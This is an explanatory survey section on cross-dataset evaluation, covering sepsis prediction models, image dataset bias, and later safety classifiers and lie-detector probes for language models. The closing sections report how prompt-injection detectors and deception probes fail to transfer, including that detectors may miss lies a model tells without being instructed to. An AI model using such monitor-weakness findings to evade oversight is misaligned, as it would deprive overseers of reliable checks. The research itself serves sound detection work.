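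Later studies tested the model more widely, and in 2022 Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four health systems.

| Where | Version | Hospital encounters | Share with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Medicine, 2018–2019 | 1 | 38,455 | 6.6% | 0.63 |
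| Nine hospitals, 2020–2022 | 1 | 806,717 | 4.0–12.1% | 0.54–0.72 |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 1 | 227,091 | 2.2–7.1% | 0.65–0.84 |
| The same four systems | 2, tuned at each site | 227,091 | 2.2–7.1% | 0.82–0.92 |

Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, among the nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Its AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12%, and 0.72 at each of the two with the lowest rates.

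The second version of Epic's sepsis model beat the first at all four health systems, on the same patients and with the same definition of sepsis. This comparison doesn't show how much local tuning helped, because Epic had also changed the type of model and every site had tuned the new version. But a hospital does need local data to choose an alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert had to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. Even with thresholds set locally, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

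Both camps cite the first version as evidence. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) subtitled their editorial on the Michigan study *The Importance of External Validation*, and the study does show what an independent test can reveal about a vendor's figures. Youssef and colleagues see Epic's decision to tune the second version at each hospital as a sign that the search for one universal model has failed. The Michigan study fits both accounts because it was an outside test of Epic's claim and a local test for Michigan. The nine-hospital results favour local testing more clearly. If Epic had published one outside result before release, it could have been 0.72 or 0.54, and another hospital could not have predicted its own result from either.

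A local test can also overstate a model's accuracy if the hospital counts predictions made too late to help. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients. The first version of the model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when doctors already suspected it.

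### Small hospitals, early harm and general claims

Many hospitals would struggle to collect enough cases for local validation. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year and a sepsis rate of 2.2%, the lowest in the table, would see 110 cases a year and need up to 22 months to reach that number. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning its second version, and that hospital would need at least seven years to collect them. If it stopped at 20 cases, an AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so the hospital couldn't tell a poor model from a fairly good one.

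Youssef and colleagues reply that even small amounts of local data can help, and cite a model of patient deterioration that researchers successfully adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. But to test an adapted model, a hospital still needs cases it didn't use for tuning, and new ones for every later check. Mitchell, Dee and Celi, in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that leaving data-poor regions out of medical datasets may perpetuate global health inequity. If safety depends on local data, hospitals in those regions are also the least able to check the models they buy.

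Another objection is that patients may be harmed before anyone runs the local test. Silent mode prevents this only where hospitals use it, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis models without validating them. The developer runs an outside test once, before sale, and this could spare hundreds of hospitals from discovering the same fault separately. Publishing a bad result isn't enough to protect patients either, since more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

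Local results also can't support a general claim. If a paper says that a model detects sepsis, without naming a hospital, good results at one hospital don't establish that, however often the test is repeated there. Tests at many sites can support such a claim and also help a hospital that has no data of its own. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, with an expected range of 0.63 to 0.87 in a new group. The expected ratio of actual to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so at a new hospital the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many. A hospital that saw these results would know to check the predicted risks against its own patients before using them.

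The two demands are compatible when they apply to different decisions. A developer who claims that a model works across hospitals can report results from many of them, and a hospital that wants to use the model can then test it locally. The demands conflict when a developer offers a model only for the hospital where they built it. A blanket cross-dataset requirement would make the developer test it elsewhere, which Sperrin and colleagues would consider wasted research unless someone planned to use the model there.

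## Whether training on web-scale data removes dataset bias

Most of the image collections in the 2011 experiments were small by later standards. Developers now train image models on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web. If such a collection contained nearly everything a camera might record, every test set would resemble the training data, and requiring results on a second dataset would achieve little. Researchers can check this by comparing large web collections to see whether they still differ. A more direct check is to test models trained on them with pictures from elsewhere, including pictures of places and objects that the web seldom shows.

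### Telling web collections apart

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the 2011 dataset-naming test with six large image collections. YFCC has 100 million pictures from Flickr, and CC has 12 million captioned pictures from across the internet. DataComp and LAION each have a billion or more from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. WIT comes from Wikipedia, and ImageNet from search engines. For each test, they trained a network on a million images per collection and tested it on 10,000 new ones from each. With YFCC, CC and DataComp, the network identified the right source for 84.7% of the images, while guessing would get 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, with unlimited time to browse the training images.

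There are twenty ways to choose three of the six collections. Accuracy was above 62% for all twenty and above 80% for sixteen. The other four are the ones that include both DataComp and LAION, whose makers filtered pictures from Common Crawl in similar ways. Even a network with 7,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), instead of the usual 27 million, got 72.4% right on YFCC, CC and DataComp.

As a control, Liu and He drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. With up to 10,000 images in each and no random image alteration, the network learned the source of every training image, but on new images it was right about 33% of the time, which is chance. With 100,000 images in each, it couldn't learn the training images. Random samples from one collection have no systematic differences, so the network could only memorise. The networks trained on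 the real collections did well on new images, and improved with more training data, so they must have found systematic differences between the collections.

The control doesn't show what those differences are. Networks might have picked up technical traces, such as those left by each collection's file compression. Liu and He tried to disrupt these traces by adding noise, blurring the images or reducing their resolution. Accuracy was lowest, at 68.4%, when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the networks used more than technical traces, but said the exact form of the bias remained unclear.

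### Traces of image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the main clue to which dataset a picture came from is its original size. Pictures about 100 pixels across are most common in DataComp, and those about 640 pixels across are most common in CC. Researchers resize them all to 224 by 224 pixels before training, which leaves traces that depend on the original size.

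To test this, they trained three networks to tell images from YFCC, CC and DataComp apart, with accuracies of 84% to 87%, and then showed them computer-generated textures with no meaningful content. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp. They assigned 49% to 57% of the 640-pixel textures to CC, a much weaker effect but still above chance. In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every picture to 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 to obscure its original size. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%, which is still about twice chance, so image size seems to explain a good part of the networks' success but not all of it.

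In a third experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each picture, enlarged it again and subtracted the result from the original. Networks trained only on the remainder reached 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly better than those trained on the full pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou take this as evidence that resizing traces are enough to identify a dataset. But the subtraction also leaves fine detail, including the outlines of objects, so the networks may still have had some content to learn from.

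### Comparing content

To compare content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, the pretrained network also used in the polyp study. DINOv2 turns each picture into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. An algorithm sorted the pictures into three clusters by the similarity of their lists, without using collection labels. The researchers then matched clusters to collections in the way that gave the highest accuracy, 47.0%. With five collections, the accuracy was 31.5%, where chance is 20%.

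Saleknia and Sabokrou describe these figures as near chance, although 47% is almost 14 points above chance. Some differences in content are also easy to see among the correctly clustered pictures. Those from CC mostly showed people, clothing and indoor scenes, DataComp's looked like commercial product photographs, and YFCC's were mainly landscapes, streets and vehicles.

Clustering can also miss differences in content, because it groups pictures by whatever varies most among them. Suppose one collection shows dogs and cars in rich countries and another shows them in poor ones. An algorithm set to produce two clusters would probably put the dogs in one and the cars in the other. Each cluster would then contain equal shares of both collections, and accuracy would be at the chance level of 50%, even if a trained classifier could separate the collections easily. A linear classifier trained on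 the DINOv2 lists identified the correct source for 66.9% of the pictures from YFCC, CC and DataComp.

Some of that 66.9% may still come from image size. The same type of classifier distinguished DataComp images from artificially enlarged copies 76.6% of the time, although the content was the same, while clustering stayed at 50%. So clustering may understate the difference in content, and the linear classifier may overstate it. Both methods also depend on which features DINOv2 captures. DINOv2 was itself trained on web images, and Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that it may miss specialised subjects that were rare in its training data.

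As in 2011, being able to tell two collections apart doesn't prove that a model trained on one will fail on the other. Liu and He found that a network could tell ImageNet's test images from those of its rebuilt version, ImageNetV2, 81.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet models rank in almost the same order on both test sets, and their accuracy is only a few points lower on ImageNetV2 after Engstrom and colleagues' correction.

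Similarity between collections doesn't guarantee good transfer either. Two collections could be identical except that 1% of the pictures in the first show homes in rural Africa and none in the second do. Even the best possible program would correctly guess which collection a picture came from only 50.5% of the time, but a model trained on the second collection might fail in every one of those homes.

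### Transfer between web collections

Liu and He also measured transfer directly. Because the six collections don't share a set of labels, Liu and He couldn't compare accuracy at recognising objects. Instead, they trained a network on each collection to match two altered versions of the same picture from among many others. The table shows each network's loss on new images (lower is better).

| Trained on | YFCC | CC | DataComp | WIT | LAION | ImageNet |
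|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | **1.76** | 2.20 | 2.67 | 2.08 | 2.76 | 2.03 |
| CC | 1.97 | **1.76** | 1.89 | 2.01 | 1.87 | 1.97 |
| DataComp | 2.22 | 1.89 | **1.77** | 2.16 | 1.80 | 2.02 |
| WIT | 1.97 | 2.06 | 2.24 | **1.74** | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| LAION | 2.33 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 2.24 | **1.78** | 2.10 |
| ImageNet | 1.94 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.16 | 2.23 | **1.74** |
| All six, same total | 1.94 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.86 |

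On every collection, the network trained on that collection did best. Average loss was 1.76 when networks were tested on their own collection and 2.10, or 19% higher, when they were tested on others. The gap varied widely between pairs of collections. Networks had the most trouble telling DataComp and LAION apart, and training on one instead of the other barely increased the loss, while the network trained on YFCC did far worse on both. How easily networks can tell two collections apart may therefore give a rough warning that a network trained on one will do poorly on the other, though it doesn't measure that failure directly.

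Mixing the collections also helped. The network trained on a sixth of the images from each had the lowest average loss, 1.87, but it was still worse on each collection than the network trained on that collection alone.

On a second task, filling in hidden parts of a picture, the average loss was only about 2% higher on other collections. Neither task measures how many objects a model would misidentify. The results therefore show that web collections still differ in ways that affect training, but not that the effect matters when a model is used.

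### Why CLIP lost less accuracy

CLIP provides stronger support for web-scale training. OpenAI trained it on 400 million web pictures to match each picture with its caption. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, but CLIP loses only 6. On drawings and on objects in unusual positions, it also does better than its ImageNet score would predict. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible reasons for this robustness: the number of pictures, the kind of pictures, the training captions, the text prompts used in testing and the training objective.

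To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some networks on these pictures with the captions and others with the usual class labels. Both kinds of network showed roughly the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other test sets, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Captions therefore did not improve robustness when the pictures were the same.

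Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, changing the pictures while using very little language. They took a network trained on about 15 million YFCC pictures without text and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose titles or descriptions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the other test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same 15 million pictures with their full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were more robust than ImageNet-trained models of similar accuracy.

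Changing the prompts or using a similar training objective on ImageNet pictures made little difference to robustness. The number of pictures is also unlikely to be the cause, since adding more from the same source only moves models along the line. Fang and colleagues therefore attribute CLIP's robustness almost entirely to its more diverse training pictures. Their experiments show that replacing ImageNet with YFCC matters, but they didn't test diversity separately, so some other property of the YFCC pictures could be responsible. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the cause an open question.

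The result fits the idea that broad training data makes more test sets familiar. But CLIP still loses accuracy on some of them. All the test sets in the study also use ImageNet's classes, so they don't measure how CLIP would perform on kinds of pictures that are rare in its training data.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Shortcuts can also survive in models trained on very broad data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures. A model might say that it is raining because someone in a sunny picture is holding an umbrella.

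GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrongly answered 11,225 of the 55,911 questions in four existing benchmarks. It then suggested which of these errors came from shortcuts, and people checked its suggestions, leaving 194 questions. For each question, the team generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions where the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

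The team then tested fifteen models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None scored above 37.9% on the 124 original questions, where random guessing would give 40.7%. Scores ranged from 23% to 51% on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

The scores on the original questions are low partly because Yang and colleagues selected questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o scored only 15% on them but 47% on the generated pictures. The study shows that models from different companies share some shortcuts, but it doesn't show that shortcuts cause many errors overall, because the 124 questions are only about 0.2% of those the team started with. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

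Fine-tuning reduced these errors. After training on generated pictures, the smallest Qwen model in the study improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on original questions involving shortcuts it hadn't seen in training, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models depend on shortcuts for part of their usual performance. Another possibility is that the fine-tuned model had learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is usually right. If a developer had tested the models on only one set of questions, the choice of set would have determined which model looked better.

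### Household objects around the world

Pictures on the web come disproportionately from some countries and from people with enough money to take and share them. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, 2019) tested how much this affects object recognition, using Dollar Street's photographs of everyday objects from 264 homes in 54 countries. They ran five commercial recognition services and one network trained on public data, and counted an answer as correct if any of a system's first five guesses matched the object's label.

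Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, after adjusting for local prices. It was about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems mistook soap in a Nepalese home for food. DeVries and colleagues found that three widely used image collections had few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. They also blamed searching for training pictures in English, since a search for "wedding" in Hindi, for instance, brings up different-looking pictures.

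Later models trained on far more data had the same problem. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, another collection of household objects from around the world. They measured the gap between the regions where a model did best and worst, typically Europe and Africa. On Dollar Street, the gap averaged 14.5 points for ResNets, an older type of network, and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the figures were 5.0 and 6.5. Neither larger models nor more training data narrowed the gap, but the margins of error were too wide to show that it grew with scale.

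Richards and colleagues also report that the Dollar Street gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that recognises very little in any region can't have a large gap. The best models were more accurate than the weakest in both regions, but the gain was almost twice as large in Europe.

Part of the Dollar Street gap may come from the dataset's labels, which sometimes name objects by their use. A picture labelled "refrigerator" may show pots for keeping things cool. If a straw mat is labelled "bed", a model that answered "straw mat" would be marked wrong even though it had recognised the object. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels the pictures with both the object and its function, so the mat becomes a "straw mat" and an "object used for sleeping".

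Newer general-purpose models also seem to do worse on objects that are rare online. In *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025), Gemini and GPT-4 recognised 48% and 51% of products with thousands of pictures on the web, but 30% and 32% of specialised equipment with fewer than 500. This is weak evidence that rarity caused the difference, because the two groups had only 150 and 100 test pictures, and specialised equipment may be harder to identify for other reasons.

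Better-chosen data can narrow the regional gap. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network on part of Dollar Street. Its accuracy on the rest of Dollar Street rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Some of this improvement probably came from learning how Dollar Street labels things. But the network also improved on GeoDE, which it had never trained on. Its accuracy there rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the regional gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

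The result of a cross-dataset evaluation therefore depends heavily on the second dataset. Across the 98 models, each point gained on ImageNet came with 1.18 points on ImageNetV2 but only 0.53 on Dollar Street. A developer who used ImageNetV2 as the second dataset would have seen progress carry over in full and missed that it was much slower in the homes Dollar Street covers.

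## Whether safety classifiers and lie detectors carry over to new datasets

AI developers use safety classifiers to screen what people send to a language model and what the model sends back. They usually train these classifiers on several separately collected datasets, since each one covers only a few kinds of harm. Cross-dataset evaluation takes less work here than in medicine, because developers can leave one dataset out of training and test on it without collecting or labelling new data.

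### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, tested whether detectors of malicious prompts carry over to new datasets. Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.99 for such detectors, using test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. About 47% were malicious, such as requests for harmful material or attempts to make an AI system ignore its instructions. The rest were ordinary questions, tasks and emails.

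Fomin's detectors are probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model produces when it processes a prompt. The main probe used 4,096 activations from the last layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is malicious.

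Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, leaving 17, and ran a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test like the one Khosla and colleagues had used on image collections. In each of 17 rounds, Fomin trained a probe on 16 datasets and used it to score every prompt in the one left out.

In symbols, the result for one dataset is

LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on all datasets except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ).

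Accuracy can be calculated for each dataset, but AUC often can't, because it requires both malicious and benign prompts and 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one kind. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 rounds and calculated a single AUC. For comparison, Fomin also used ordinary five-fold cross-validation, in which every dataset supplies both training and test prompts.

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC under LODO | Gap reported by Fomin |
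|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points. With Llama, a randomly chosen malicious prompt scored below a randomly chosen benign one in 0.4% of pairs in cross-validation and 8.8% under LODO, 22 times as often.

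Pooling may exaggerate the gap. The 17 LODO probes were trained on different mixtures of data, and if some of them give generally higher scores, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks the prompts within its own test dataset well. The five cross-validation probes were trained on nearly the same mixture, so pooling hardly affects their AUC. But anyone who uses such a detector has to set a threshold in advance, and Fomin's results at a fixed threshold also got worse. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. On a dataset that was half malicious, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

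The losses were also hard to predict from one language model to the next. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the malicious prompts in one left-out dataset and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none, although both had cross-validation AUCs above 0.99.

### Datasets with only one label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only benign ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also gives away the label. A probe can learn that text laid out like an Enron email is benign, and it will be right about every Enron email in a same-source test. The pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues studied could use a similar but weaker shortcut, since one hospital had far more pneumonia than the other.

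Fomin tested how easily a classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from. Logistic regression on the same Llama activations identified the correct dataset for 89.1% of prompts, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

The gap also appears in datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, so single-label datasets can't account for all of it. Across five of these mixed datasets, the gap averaged 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. Fomin left out the sixth mixed dataset because 95% of its prompts are malicious. Including it raises the average to 41.1 points. Fomin doesn't name the measure behind these averages, so they aren't directly comparable with the AUC gaps in the table.

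### The retention score

To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active for any one prompt. Single features are easier to interpret than single activations. A probe trained on them gives feature j a coefficient wⱼ, and retraining without dataset i gives a new coefficient wⱼ(without i). The retention score is the smallest ratio of new to old:

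rⱼ = min over i of wⱼ(without i) / wⱼ.

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 0.80 when the probe trains on three datasets. The coefficient is 0.76 without the first dataset, 0.80 without the second and 0.04 without the third. Dividing each by 0.80 gives ratios of 0.95, 1.00 and 0.05. The retention score is the lowest ratio, 0.05, so nearly all of the feature's weight depended on the third dataset. If the three coefficients had been 0.76, 0.80 and 0.72, the score would have been 0.90.

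Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its score is below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma. The share of shortcuts rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

A feature with a low score may still be useful on other datasets. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of malicious prompt, a feature that correctly recognises that kind will lose its weight when the dataset is left out. Weight can also move between features that tend to occur together. Conversely, a shortcut that several datasets share can have a score near 1, because the others still support it when any one of them is left out.

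Removing the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for improving transfer, such as reweighting the datasets or penalising the probe for recognising them, changed average performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin suspects that the activations that distinguish datasets overlap with those that distinguish malicious prompts, so removing the first also damages the second.

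### When the left-out dataset isn't very new

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation can also be too easy. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, have an exact duplicate in another dataset, so some left-out prompts had already appeared in training. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap.

Datasets can also resemble each other without sharing prompts. Two of the 17 consist of direct requests for harmful material. The probes caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin left out one of the two datasets at a time, but 44.6% when Fomin left out both, so that training contained no dataset of this kind. Across all datasets, leaving out whole categories instead of single datasets lowered accuracy by a further 2.6 points. Measuring how a detector performs on an unfamiliar kind of harm therefore requires an out-of-population test, and LODO is one only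 if no other training dataset covers that kind.

A detector can also seem to transfer poorly because the new dataset defines the target differently. Fomin ran two publicly available detectors of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will process. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of benign prompts but missed every direct request for harmful material. Such requests aren't prompt injections, so the misses probably reflect the detector's purpose more than its quality. Deepset's detector flagged 82.4% of benign prompts, which would be a failure under any definition.

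### Lie detectors trained on simple facts

Researchers also train probes to detect when a language model gives a false answer to a question it answers correctly in other circumstances. Real cases of strategic deception are scarce and hard to label, so researchers train many of these probes on simple facts. The probes are meant to work on data unlike their training data, so their scores on data from the same source are weak evidence of whether they are useful.

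Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Each training example is an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement, such as one about the blue whale. The same statement appears after both instructions, and the probe learns to tell which instruction came before it. The researchers ignored the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement so that the probe couldn't simply judge whether the statement turned out to be true.

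They then tested the probe on ten datasets of the model's own replies in more realistic situations, such as pressure to mislead someone. Its average AUC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.374, worse than chance, on a dataset where the model faces pressure to contradict facts it has learned. Probes trained and tested on the same deception dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, though some of that performance may come from shortcuts because the training and test data share a source.

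The wording of the training instructions mattered more than anything else the team varied, accounting for 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.5% for the choice of training facts. The researchers wrote dozens of alternative pairs of instructions, many aimed at a particular type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The best single pair, chosen with small samples from three of the ten datasets, raised the average AUC to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, an upper limit that a developer could not expect to reach in practice. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each.

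### More training data, worse transfer

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies from several language models. They report that the collection's creators had found that existing detectors systematically failed on some types of lie, especially those that can't be identified from the conversation alone.

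For training, Goyal and colleagues used replies in which a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) told the model either to be truthful or to deceive the user about simple statements. They tested the detectors on new replies of the same type and on three other types of lie:

- The model denies knowing something after the user states a harmful intention.
- The model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions.
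- The model claims the opposite of its established description of itself, as part of a game.

Detectors with the most training data and full access to four language models' activations averaged an AUC of 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on the others. Not every language model had data for every type, so the 0.67 averages different combinations for different models. On Llama 3.3 70B, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.18 for the game to 0.49 for the changed answers, where the detector was at chance.

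The detectors' AUC on familiar lies kept rising as the researchers added training examples, up to 3,000. On unfamiliar lies, AUC held steady up to about 560 examples and then declined. The declines were small, between 0.015 and 0.028 on average, and a few combinations of model and lie type improved. But a developer who relied on AUC on familiar lies would have kept adding data without seeing that the detector was getting worse at other lies.

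The game is the easiest of the three types for a Llama detector, and Natarajan and colleagues' probe also did very well on a Liars' Bench dataset based on it. The game's system prompts can tell the model to lie, much as the training prompts did. Goyal and colleagues suggest that their detectors may have partly learned to recognise that instruction. If so, they would be least useful when a model lies without being told to, the case that worries safety researchers most.

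### Separating lies from the prompts that produce them

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tests this suspicion more directly. The team asked three language models to answer factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept 8,916 replies after checking that the assistant's answers were right and the characters' answers were wrong.

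In this dataset, the system prompt reveals the label because every false answer follows a character prompt, so the team made a second version in which both the true and the false answer follow the same character prompt. They also built a test for instruction-following. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One reply, "(13)", is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and the other, "[11]", follows the rule but is wrong.

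The table gives AUCs for some of the detectors on Llama 3.3 70B. A detector with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rate true answers as more dishonest than false ones.

| What the detector learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities and translations, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True facts after an honest or a dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
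| Role-play in which a character has a reason to lie or to be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The team's own mixture of facts and forced false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All the detectors look fairly good in the first column, but when the same prompt came before both answers, two of the five earlier detectors in the table fell below chance. The two that barely changed had been trained on data in which the prompt didn't reveal whether the answer was true. All five did badly on the instruction-following test, so they seem to classify replies that break an instruction as lies. Lying and breaking instructions often go together in the detectors' usual training data, because developers train assistants to be truthful.

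The team also trained its own detector on questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience. Its perfect score on the instruction-following test is expected, because the researchers designed the training data with that problem in mind. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, since its training data contained no such characters. It also scored at least 0.900 in both versions of the character test on two Gemma models. But passing tests for known shortcuts doesn't rule out other shortcuts. On one of the Gemma models, the "Did you lie?" detector passed all three of the team's shortcut tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

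Whether a low score on the character dataset counts as a failure depends on what the detector is for. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false answer as a lie even when the model is playing a character, because the answer could still mislead a user. Natarajan and colleagues expect AI companies to want detectors that ignore harmless role-play. A detector that did this perfectly would do badly on the character dataset, so a comparison across the two groups' datasets partly measures the difference in how they define a lie.

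### Evidence that lie detectors can transfer

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) found much better transfer. A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history (AUC 1.0), and every other pairing of the three subjects gave the same result. The experiment used twelve facts per subject and a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. All the lies came from one role-play prompt, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

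In a harder test, Nyoma transferred probes between three small models from different families. The models' activations aren't directly comparable, so Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations that the same model produces for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one family and tested on another averaged an AUC of 0.933. Nyoma also collected lies using a game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. When both the family and the way of eliciting lies changed, the average AUC was 0.821.

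This is the best evidence so far that lies have something in common across models, but it may partly reflect prompt length. The prompts that produced lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between two of the three model families stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer in pairings with the third, Phi-3, fell sharply or reversed, with one pairing dropping from 0.96 to nearly zero. Phi-3's activations were unusually sensitive to the padding, so Nyoma draws no conclusion about the cause.

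Length could explain the transfer from role-play to the game, but so could the instruction to lie, which Goyal and colleagues suspect detectors respond to. Both ways of producing lies tell the model to say something false, and no test used von Klinski and colleagues' method of placing an honest and a dishonest answer after the same prompt.

Nyoma also tried a measure that needs no training at all. For the matrix of activations at each layer, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the residual rank is

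RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

Residual rank is high when the activations vary in many directions instead of being concentrated in eight. On three instruction-following models, its average over layers was higher for the lie than for the honest answer to the same question in all 92 pairs. The measure uses no training data, so it can't pick up shortcuts from a training set. But comparing two answers to the same question is easier than judging one answer alone, and on the smallest model residual rank was also raised for genuine mistakes.

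### Thin coverage in safety training

Datasets also differ in which harms they cover, and this affects the safety training of language models as well as separate detectors. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used pairs of safe and unsafe answers to train three models to prefer the safe answer, then tested the models on three separately collected sets of harmful requests. Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of those prompts but 39% of the test prompts.

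| | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful answers, standard training | Harmful answers, easy-to-hard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinly covered categories | 14% | 39% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| Well-covered categories | 86% | 61% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

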